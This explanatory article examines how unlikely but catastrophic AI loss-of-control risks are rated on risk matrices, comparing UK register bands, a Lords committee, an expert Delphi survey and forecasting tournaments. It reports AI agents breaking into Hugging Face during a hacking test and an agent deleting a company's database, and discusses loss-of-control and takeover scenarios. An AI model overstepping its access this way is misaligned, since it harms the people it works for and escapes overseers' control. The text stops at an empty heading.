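# Unlikely but catastrophic AI risks in risk matrices: how to rate them, watch them and fund them in proportion

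## What is a risk matrix, and where does an unlikely catastrophe fall on it?

A risk matrix is a grid for comparing dangers of very different kinds. One axis shows likelihood and the other shows impact, each divided into a few bands, and each risk goes into the cell where its two bands meet. Governments, hospitals, banks and engineering firms use such grids to decide what to deal with first. They usually keep one alongside a risk register, a list that gives every risk a rating, an owner and a planned response. The method is easiest to apply to fairly common events, where analysts have past cases to count, and hardest to apply to those in the corner of lowest likelihood and highest impact. That corner holds reactor accidents and, in recent years, scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. An organisation can neglect a danger there because it will probably never happen, or overspend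 on one because the harm would be so large.

In 1981 the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a combination of a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood and its consequence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI, alongside a shorter one from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, which combines only the probability of harm and its severity. The scenario is important to include for rare catastrophes, because nobody can say how likely "a flood" is without first saying how deep, how long and where.

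### From a scenario to a cell

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. For each one, the responsible department writes a scenario with help from outside experts, then estimates the chance that it will occur at least once within a set period, called the horizon. The horizon is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. Malicious acts have no frequency record like those kept for river floods, so analysts weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and convert the result into a percentage.

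Impact takes more steps. Officials score the scenario on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the most severe of these consequences drive the overall score, so a scenario can reach the top band without a large death toll. The two scales look like this:

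| Score | Likelihood within the horizon | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 25% | Catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 1 | below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions |

The thresholds for deaths and cost come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). The 2026 edition appears to keep them: Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives its figures for a "moderate" risk as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

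Both scales are logarithmic. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it. The bands for deaths rise by roughly the same factor, so moving one band down in likelihood and one band up in impact leaves the expected number of deaths about the same. For example, the geometric middle of the 5–25% band is about 11%, and that of the moderate impact band is about 90 deaths, which gives about ten expected deaths. The cell one band less likely and one band worse gives about 2.2% of 450 deaths, which is also about ten. The cost bands rise by a factor of ten, so expected cost stays only roughly the same.

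A designer who wants colours to track expected deaths would therefore give cells along a diagonal the same colour. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) plots local risks on the same five likelihood bands and sorts the cells into four coloured grades: low, moderate, severe and critical. A colour is convenient for a busy committee but leaves out a good deal. In the national register, officials keep some of that detail by attaching a confidence rating to each score and drawing lines around each plotted point to show the uncertainty.

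The lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band are open-ended, so very different risks can fall in the same corner of the matrix. Likelihood scores 1 whether the chance is one in 600 or one in ten million, and impact scores 5 whether an event kills 1,100 people or everyone in the country.

The same likelihood can have very different names on different scales. The UK government calls a 5–25% likelihood "high". Its *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) also prints the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use for wording probabilities, which calls the same range "highly unlikely". UMass' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale*, from an American university system, puts anything up to 25% under "negligible". The government's scale differs from the university's because it has to separate events that are all fairly improbable, so its top band starts at 25% rather than 75%. Calling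 a risk "low likelihood" therefore means very little until the speaker gives the percentage and the time horizon.

### The worst case, within reason

Before officials can rate a risk, they have to choose which version of it to rate, because a flood, for example, can fill a few cellars or submerge a city. The UK government rates the reasonable worst-case scenario, which it defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic, it is a new pathogen that makes half the population ill.

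The reasonable worst case is meant to keep planning proportionate. A local authority that equipped itself for the worst flood imaginable would have no money left for the floods it will actually face, but planning for the average flood would leave it helpless in a bad one. The reasonable worst case seems to me a sensible compromise for deciding how many pumps and beds to buy.

Officials exclude the extremes before they rate a risk, so the very unlikely and very harmful end of the distribution, which analysts call tail risk, gets no score rather than a low one. Officials acknowledge in the guide that a real pandemic could infect more than half the population, but the published likelihood of 5–25% applies only to the scenario they chose, and worse versions have no cell in the matrix. The guide also gives no percentage below which an extreme is too unlikely to include. The cutoff can hardly be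 the intelligence yardstick's 5–25%, since the register rates scenarios below 0.2%. As a partial remedy, officials can add another version of a risk as a separate scenario if it would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning, and they have done so for several risks.

### A power cut and a pandemic

Two risks in the 2026 register are in the top impact band but differ in likelihood. The first is a failure of the whole national electricity network, which the government describes as a low-likelihood risk with catastrophic impact. Consumers without generators would lose power instantly, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would soon fail too. The government's latest assessment draws on the surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal in 2025. The second risk is a pandemic, with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years.

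If that pandemic range held steady for forty years, roughly a working life, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be between 34% and 90%. An emergency planner therefore has a substantial chance of seeing one, but will probably retire without seeing a national blackout and must still keep the generators serviced. Preparing for risks at the low-likelihood end of the top row is difficult in practice because most of the people doing the work will never see the event they are preparing for.

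Both positions on the grid are estimates, and closer study can change them greatly. Failure of the water supply moved from the lowest impact band in the 2025 edition to the highest in 2026. The UK government attributes the change to further analysis, which indicated much worse effects on essential services than it had anticipated. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, lists water failure and the pandemic as the most severe risks facing the country. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* presents the register as a planning tool, not a prediction, and any single cell should probably be read the same way.

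### How the horizon changes the rating

A likelihood without a period attached is incomplete, and the choice of period can move a risk from one band to another with no change in the danger itself. If an event has the same chance *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A hazard with a 10% chance of occurring over five years has about a 2.1% chance of occurring in any one year, if the risk is the same every year. On the British scale, the five-year figure scores 4 and the one-year figure scores 3, so an organisation that plans year by year would rate the same hazard one band lower.

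The register plots risks assessed over two different periods on the same grid. A natural hazard with a steady 2.1% chance a year has a 10% chance of occurring over its five-year period and scores 4. A terrorist plot with the same yearly chance has only about a 4% chance over its two-year period and scores 3. The government uses the shorter period for malicious threats because they change faster, but anyone comparing the two kinds of risk on the grid should allow for the difference.

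Over long periods the effect grows. Consider a risk at the very top of the lowest band, 0.2% per five years. Held constant for 75 years, which is fifteen such periods, it adds up to

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3%.

A government minister planning five years ahead can reasonably call this risk remote, but a child born this year has a 3% chance of seeing it happen in their lifetime. Few people would consider 3% small for an event that kills a large part of the population.

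The assumption that the chance stays constant is doubtful for a new technology. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 0.2% in the first five years and doubles in each five-year period after that. Over 25 years the cumulative chance is about 6%, compared with 1% if it had stayed flat. Both risks would have received the same rating in the first five years, because a matrix shows one period at a time and doesn't indicate whether a risk is rising.

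### Where AI comes in

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire, a flood or a bombing. A chronic risk, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance, weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years. Only acute risks go on the matrix. The 2025 edition explains that probability-and-impact scoring works less well for slow, systemic problems, so officials study those separately.

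The government classes artificial intelligence as a chronic risk. AI still affects the matrix indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks feed into acute ones, and the guide gives the example of AI making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. But no entry on the 2025 matrix describes an AI system that has escaped human control, and the 2026 guide mentions none among its additions. The chronic classification makes sense for AI's gradual effects on work or public information, but a sudden loss of control would be a discrete event calling for an emergency response, which is how the government describes an acute risk. It is also unclear whether such an event should be assessed over five years or two. It would start as an accident, which suggests five, but the technology changes at least as fast as any terrorist threat, which suggests two.

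Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and people can regain control only at great cost, or not at all. The term covers a very wide range of events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from laws, reports and research papers and found no agreement among them. A bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal counts a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which includes ordinary malfunctions. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

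To bring some order to this, they took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They used economic damage as a stand-in for both, and they do not claim that their boundaries are exact. The result is three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. An AI agent that deletes a company's records, until an engineer cuts off its access and restores a backup, would be an example.
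- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. The example that Stix and colleagues give is human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is a threshold of economic damage that American agencies use to identify national-level events. It seems to be the $1.4 billion marked on the severity axis, which would put deviations in the three lower bands of the British impact scale and bounded events in the upper two. Strict loss of control belongs in the top band but far exceeds its minimum of about 1,000 deaths, since the United Kingdom alone has nearly 70 million people.

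The likelihood column is harder to fill. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the probability of any scenario. They argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, but that claim has no time horizon, so it cannot be placed on a grid. Still, any event at least as bad as a bounded loss of control is also at least as bad as a deviation, so the chance of an event "this bad or worse" cannot increase as the degree rises. For example, an analyst might give 30% over five years to a deviation or worse, 2% to a bounded event or worse, and 0.05% to a strict one. These invented figures fall in likelihood bands 5, 3 and 1, and in three separate cells. Two people who agreed on all these figures could still disagree about whether "AI loss of control" is likely, if one meant deviations and the other meant extinction.

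Under the reasonable worst-case rule, officials describe the worst plausible version of a risk and leave out highly unlikely extremes. An official who accepted the figures above would most naturally describe a bounded event. Strict loss of control would then not appear on the grid, for the same reason that the worst imaginable pandemic does not.

### What a low-likelihood cell leads to

Organisations usually respond to an unlikely but catastrophic risk by accepting it, watching it, mitigating it, preparing for it, or combining these responses.

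Accepting a risk means recording it, naming an owner and spending nothing further. This is reasonable when the harm is bearable or when every remedy costs more than it saves, but it is hard to defend when the only argument is that the event has not happened yet.

Watching a risk costs a little more. Evidence from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how this works for the classified national assessment. Officials ask whether a proposed risk has consequences that no existing entry covers, and whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences. They mark risks that fall short of the thresholds as "under review", to be looked at again.

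Mitigation lowers the likelihood of a disaster, or the harm it would do, in advance. For AI systems, Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the permissions a task requires, and thinking through every action a new tool would make possible before giving it to the system. These steps are appealing largely because they don't require knowing how likely a disaster is.

Preparation reduces the harm an event does if it happens. Critical sites install backup generators, and the government maintains stockpiles and response teams for consequences that many different risks share. A hospital that loses power needs its generator whether a storm, a saboteur or a runaway AI system brought the grid down, so a good part of the preparation for a bounded loss of control already exists because of other risks. A strict loss of control would leave no aftermath in which to use a stockpile, so the only remaining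 options are watching and mitigation.

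## How likely do risk professionals think AI loss of control is?

There are no past cases of people permanently losing control of a powerful AI system, so any likelihood rating has to come from judgement. A House of Lords committee, a large panel of AI specialists and several groups of forecasters have offered ratings. These range from a "remote chance" to about one in six within five years, but most of the groups were answering different questions.

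### A parliamentary committee rates AI

For its February 2024 report *Large language models and generative AI*, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee found little consistency in how other bodies rated AI risks, so it borrowed the impact bands of the National Risk Register, which also covers floods and pandemics. It called its categories approximate and did not attempt the register's scoring process, so it expressed likelihoods in words rather than percentages.

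For the following three years, the committee mainly expected AI to make existing crimes easier and cheaper. It listed cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and rated the likely impacts between "minor" and "moderate". On the register's scale, that means at most 200 deaths or a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Catastrophic risks, those causing more than 1,000 deaths or more than £10 billion of damage, came next. The committee described three plausible ways one could happen. A model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical weapon. Agents able to improve and copy themselves might carry out destructive cyber attacks. A model built into the power or water supply might fail suddenly, and engineers might be unable to find the fault because they cannot trace how the model works. The last two could qualify as a bounded loss of control,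 in which people can still contain the damage but at great cost. The committee judged such catastrophes "not likely within three years" but could not rule them out. This is a weak statement, since most people would call an event with a 30% chance "not likely".

The committee treated existential risk separately because the register's table has no band for it. In its baseline scenario, governments and companies gradually build extremely capable AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and then lose control of it. They might hand over more and more decisions to systems they no longer understand, or the AI might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. To show the possible scale, the committee cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths for a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion for a biological extinction event. It concluded there was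 a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of an existential risk materialising. It judged that this would almost certainly not happen within three years and was highly likely not to happen within ten.

### Why the committee thought the chance remote

The committee's main reason was that no existing system could pose such a threat. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute told it that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those needed to pose an existential threat. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Owen Larter of Microsoft expected AI safety work to mature in the coming years. The committee also cited surveys of people in the industry. Some gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while others thought it unlikely.

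Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in his evidence that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought an AI would need in order to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to fix this.

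This evidence supports the three-year judgement better than the ten-year one. If today's systems lack several necessary abilities, a disaster in the next three years is hard to imagine. Over ten years, the argument depends on how fast researchers supply those abilities, and Russell had declined to rule out rapid progress. The committee can use the survey's 10% figure to make a rough estimate. If human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and its arrival had a 20% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe (an invented figure), the overall chance would be 2%. This estimate is only as reliable as the 10% figure and would need redoing whenever expectations about AI changed.

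The committee also described the lack of warning signs for catastrophic AI risks as an "intelligence blind spot". Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that the warning signs of a pandemic were well understood, but that nobody had spelled out equivalent signs for the more catastrophic AI risks. Russell pointed out that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which AI developers could not do. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly, and he did not believe anyone could yet analyse language models in that way. The lack of warning signs is hard to reconcile with near-certainty about the next three years, because a forecast based on today's systems would fail if capabilities rose rapidly and nobody noticed.

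The committee wrote in its recommendations that the government had "a duty to monitor all eventualities", but that this must not distract it from the opportunities of AI or from more limited, immediate risks. In its summary it went further and called the wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". Several witnesses had complained that such concerns were already drawing effort away from more immediate problems. The committee took catastrophic risks more seriously and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways to disaster and their warning signs "as an immediate priority".

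### The debate in the House of Lords

The Lords debated the findings on 21 November 2024. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, said its overall assessment still looked sound. She repeated the call for better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure, and linked it to progress towards AI agents that direct themselves. She also said that fear must not dominate the conversation and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities.

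Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it finished the inquiry, accepted most of its findings, including the need for a more balanced strategy. He agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent, but said that AI could pose an extinction risk, that world leaders and the heads of leading AI companies had recognised this, and that the risk needed a regulatory response. He argued that people put guard-rails around development in medicine and defence to protect humanity from such risks.

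Knight and the committee hardly differed on likelihood, but they disagreed about how to respond to a low one. The committee treated it mainly as a reason to prioritize other problems, while Knight treated the size of the possible harm as a reason to regulate early. A better probability estimate would not resolve this disagreement unless it was very different from the current one, because someone who wants rules at a 1% chance of extinction would probably still want them at 0.5%.

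### Which premises events have overtaken

The committee's forecast for the three years to February 2027 has held so far, as no AI system has caused anything like 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. Some of the premises behind the forecast now look weaker.

In early 2024 the committee cited research suggesting that AI agents could not yet move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. OpenAI later reported that in July 2026 a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. AI systems have also gained some of the long-term planning ability that Russell found missing. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported in May 2026 that the strongest model it had tested succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That is about the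 limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure.

Neither development shows that an AI system could overcome determined resistance from governments and armies. A 16-hour programming task is far less demanding than a months-long campaign against people trying to stop it. Other premises still hold, including the lack of agreement among experts about the long-term risk. But the committee was confident mainly because AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities, and they now lack fewer of them. "Highly likely not within the next decade" therefore needs a new argument, perhaps about safeguards or about how hard it would be for an AI to keep control after gaining it.

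### Where the British government records the risk

The committee also asked the government to publish a register of AI risks and suggested aligning it with the national assessment behind the National Risk Register. In the debate, Stowell welcomed the government's decision to take up some of the committee's suggestions.

Two years after the committee's report, the Cabinet Office was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 25 February, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He replied that officials keep all the register's risks under review so that its scenarios are the most appropriate ones for emergency preparedness. The 2025 register included AI as a chronic risk, and the government had covered it in its separate analysis of chronic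 risks. The loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The edition published that July left AI among the chronic risks, so the government has considered loss of control but does not plot it on the public grid alongside pandemics and power cuts. Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for the scenarios in the department's register, so his answer can't be used to compare them with other risks.

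This arrangement is reasonable in that the science department has the specialists and the National Risk Register exists to help people prepare for emergencies. If a loss of control would call for much the same generators and response teams as a cyber attack, a separate entry might add little. But a minister choosing between pandemic stockpiles and AI monitoring has no common public rating to start from. The committee had acknowledged in a footnote that AI may count as both a chronic and an acute risk, so the government could keep the chronic entry and add an acute scenario.

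### A panel of 272 AI specialists

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland made the largest recent attempt to quantify these risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

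The researchers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and each expert rated only the kinds they knew about. For each kind, the expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level seemed by late 2030. An expert might put 20 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic". The researchers then averaged the points across experts.

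The experts did this for two possible futures, described in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Their highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or designing weapons, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyber attacks. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

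The risk closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Saeri and colleagues report a 9% chance of a catastrophic outcome from it with pragmatic mitigations, 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual. This implies a business-as-usual figure of about 17%, give or take a point for rounding.

Readers could easily take these figures for more than they are. It would be wrong, for instance, to combine the 18 risks into a forecast that catastrophe is nearly inevitable. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurred would be

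1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The combined chance of these outcomes would be 10% if they all happened together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and warn against assuming it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, a single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count under several headings.

The average also hides disagreement. A panel in which everyone says 17% has the same mean as one in which three-quarters say 4% and the rest say 56%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and that misalignment, the study's short name for AI pursuing its own goals, was among the risks with more disagreement.

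The experts' written comments suggest that they were picturing different events. One argued that a coding agent which deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is already pursuing a goal of its own. Another expected many narrow AI systems to cause smaller economic and social harms, with no single superintelligence involved. A third doubted that AI tools could yet create their own goals. The definition they worked from is broad enough for all these views because it covers systems that act against the wishes of their designers or users, even if people can still switch them off. The 17% is therefore only a rough guide to the chance of a catastrophic loss of control.

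### Forecasting tournaments and opinion surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Saeri and colleagues report the result as roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. They also give a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, based on the tournament and a related study, but a catastrophe there meant 800 million deaths.

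They also note that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, so the bottom of the 2030 range probably comes from superforecasters and the top from experts. If so, the two groups' estimates for the same event differed by a factor of 35, and careful definitions alone will not bring everyone into agreement. It is unclear which group deserves more trust, since superforecasters' good record on elections and wars may not carry over to events that have never happened.

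An opinion survey can ask more simply whether respondents think AI is likely to get out of control, but small samples make the answers easy to misread. Suppose that in a survey of 150 risk managers, 50 in each of three countries, 20% say yes in the first country, 12% in the second and nobody in the third. The gap between the first two countries is four people, which gives little reason to think that risk managers in the first are more worried than those in the second. The zero in the third country is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%.

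The 20% in this example is a share of people, not a probability. If 20% of respondents think an event likely, the other 80% might put its chance at 40% or at one in a million. The Delphi study contains both kinds of number, and they can look alike. Its experts gave weapons and cyber attacks a 21.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and 26.8% of them named the same risk among their top three concerns. Only the 21.0% is a probability that could go on a risk matrix.

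### Why the answers differ so much

Different thresholds for a catastrophe probably explain much of the gap. The threshold in the National Risk Register is more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses within the United Kingdom. In the Delphi study it was more than 1 million deaths worldwide, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as the global collapse of democracy or privacy. For the tournament's 2030 figure, it was 800 million deaths.

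The Delphi threshold is high for deaths but fairly low for economic losses. The United Kingdom has a little under 1% of the world's population, so its proportionate share of 1 million deaths would be about 8,000, well inside the top British band. It produces about 3% of the world's output, so its share of a $100 billion loss would be about $3 billion, which falls one band lower. An AI failure could therefore count as catastrophic in the Delphi study because of its worldwide cost, but only as "significant" in the British register.

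The money threshold may also help explain why so many of the 24 risks reached 10%. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than a thousandth of it, and the experts were considering a five-year period. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after experts in a pilot test objected, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

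Readers can easily underestimate how much a higher death threshold lowers the probability of a disaster. If, for illustration, the chance of an AI disaster exceeding a given number of deaths is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million divides the chance by about 28, which turns 17% into 0.6%. That is less than twice the top of the forecasters' range for 2030, but 60 times the bottom, 0.01%. On this assumption, the threshold explains much of the gap between the specialists and the more worried forecasters, but far less of the gap between the specialists and the least worried.

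Expectations about safety work affect the figures too. The Lords committee hoped that concern would decline as "responsible development increases", which assumes mitigation. Its view is therefore better compared with the Delphi experts' 9% estimate, which also assumes mitigation, than with their 17%. Because the experts' estimate nearly halved with mitigation, whether people act on a risk can matter almost as much to its rating as how dangerous the technology is.

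The choice of respondents probably shifts the results in the same direction as the thresholds do. The Delphi experts work on AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than AI experts in general. The Lords committee heard from several AI companies and noted that some organisations may have an interest in overstating or understating risks.

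### The answers on one scale

The National Risk Register rates accidents over five years, so the simplest comparison converts every answer to that period. If a source gives a probability *P* over *T* years, and the chance is the same every year, the five-year probability is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(5/*T*).

The Delphi figures need no conversion. The tournament's forecasts cover about 77 years to the end of the century and 7 years to 2030, counting from its publication in 2023.

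The committee's words are harder to convert into percentages. "Remote chance", "highly likely" and "almost certain" all appear on the intelligence yardstick the government prints in its register, but the committee did not say it was using them in that sense. On that yardstick, "highly unlikely" covers roughly 5–25%, and a "remote chance" lies below it. If the committee was using the yardstick, "almost certain not to happen" would mean a chance below 5%, and "highly likely not to happen" a chance of 5–25%.

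| Source | Event | Stated chance | Over five years | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | AI pursuing its own goals causes a catastrophe | about 17% by 2030 | about 17% | 4 |
| Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic mitigations | the same | 9% by 2030 | 9% | 4 |
| Forecasting tournaments | AI kills 800 million people | 0.01–0.35% by 2030 | 0.007–0.25% | 1 or 2 |
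| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | human extinction from AI | 3% this century | about 0.2% | border of 1 and 2 |
| Lords committee, three years | existential catastrophe | below 5%, if read by the yardstick | below 8% | 1 to 4 |
| Lords committee, ten years | existential catastrophe | 5–25%, if read by the yardstick | 2.5–13% | 3 or 4 |

Read literally, the committee's ten-year phrase allows a higher five-year chance of human extinction than any forecaster in the table gave. The committee cannot have meant that, since it called such worries exaggerated. It probably wanted to sound less sure about ten years than about three and chose the next phrase down. The loose wording matters little in a speech, but an official using it in a risk matrix would be unable to choose between four of the five likelihood bands.

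The specialists' figures would put AI pursuing its own goals in the same likelihood band as a pandemic, and in the top impact band if the harm to the United Kingdom were large enough. The forecasters' figures would put a far worse event in or near the lowest-likelihood corner of the matrix. Someone could consistently believe both that AI has a 17% chance of causing a million deaths or $100 billion of damage and that it has a 0.2% chance of killing 800 million people.

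The conversion is least reliable for the 3% figure, which covers a whole century, because it spreads the risk evenly over that time. A forecaster who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would put almost none of the 3% in the next five years and considerably more than 0.2% in some later five-year period. The extinction risk would then score 1 today and might score 2 or 3 in twenty years, even if the forecaster's views stayed the same.

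## Can a very low probability be trusted?

The fact that a disaster has never happened is weaker evidence that it is unlikely than people tend to assume. If a disaster has the same chance every year, five years without one are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 45%. Justifying the lowest British likelihood band, below 0.2% over five years, from the record alone would take about 7,500 years without a disaster. Highly capable AI systems have existed for only a few years, so anyone who rates an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" is relying on an argument or a judgement.

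### When the argument may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what a reader should believe after an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance. They point out that the expert has really calculated something narrower, the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. With X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound", the probability that a decision-maker needs is

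P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given". The expert supplies only P(X|A). The decision-maker also has to ask how likely the argument is to fail, and how likely the catastrophe is if it does.

In their example, the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. The catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The total is

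P(X) ≈ (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a far better explanation than a one-in-a-billion piece of bad luck.

Expert analyses are probably flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite researchers who estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to calculate doses correctly, make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases.

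Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

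The correction matters mainly when the expert's figure is tiny. If the expert had calculated 10%, the same allowance for error would have left the answer at about 10%. The correction can also lower an estimate, as it should when there are doubts about an argument for near-certain catastrophe.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and critics feared that a collision might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

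Physicists used this argument to put the chance of the Brookhaven machine producing a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year of operation. Their reasoning took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues on how often experts miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, since the corrected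 limit was lower than the original one.

Giddings and Mangano strengthened the safety case for the LHC by building it from three arguments, each a backup in case the one before failed. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which current physics suggests it couldn't do. If both arguments were wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars, but astronomers can still see those stars. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

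Even so, nobody can justify the most extreme figures in this way. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance if it is flawed, the total probability is already 10⁻¹³, 27 orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁴⁰.

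Ord and colleagues also calculated how low the risk had to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, a figure they chose only for illustration, then with 6.5 billion people alive the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown this and that the safety report should not be the last word. CERN went ahead, and the LHC has since run for years without harm.

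### The term nobody can measure

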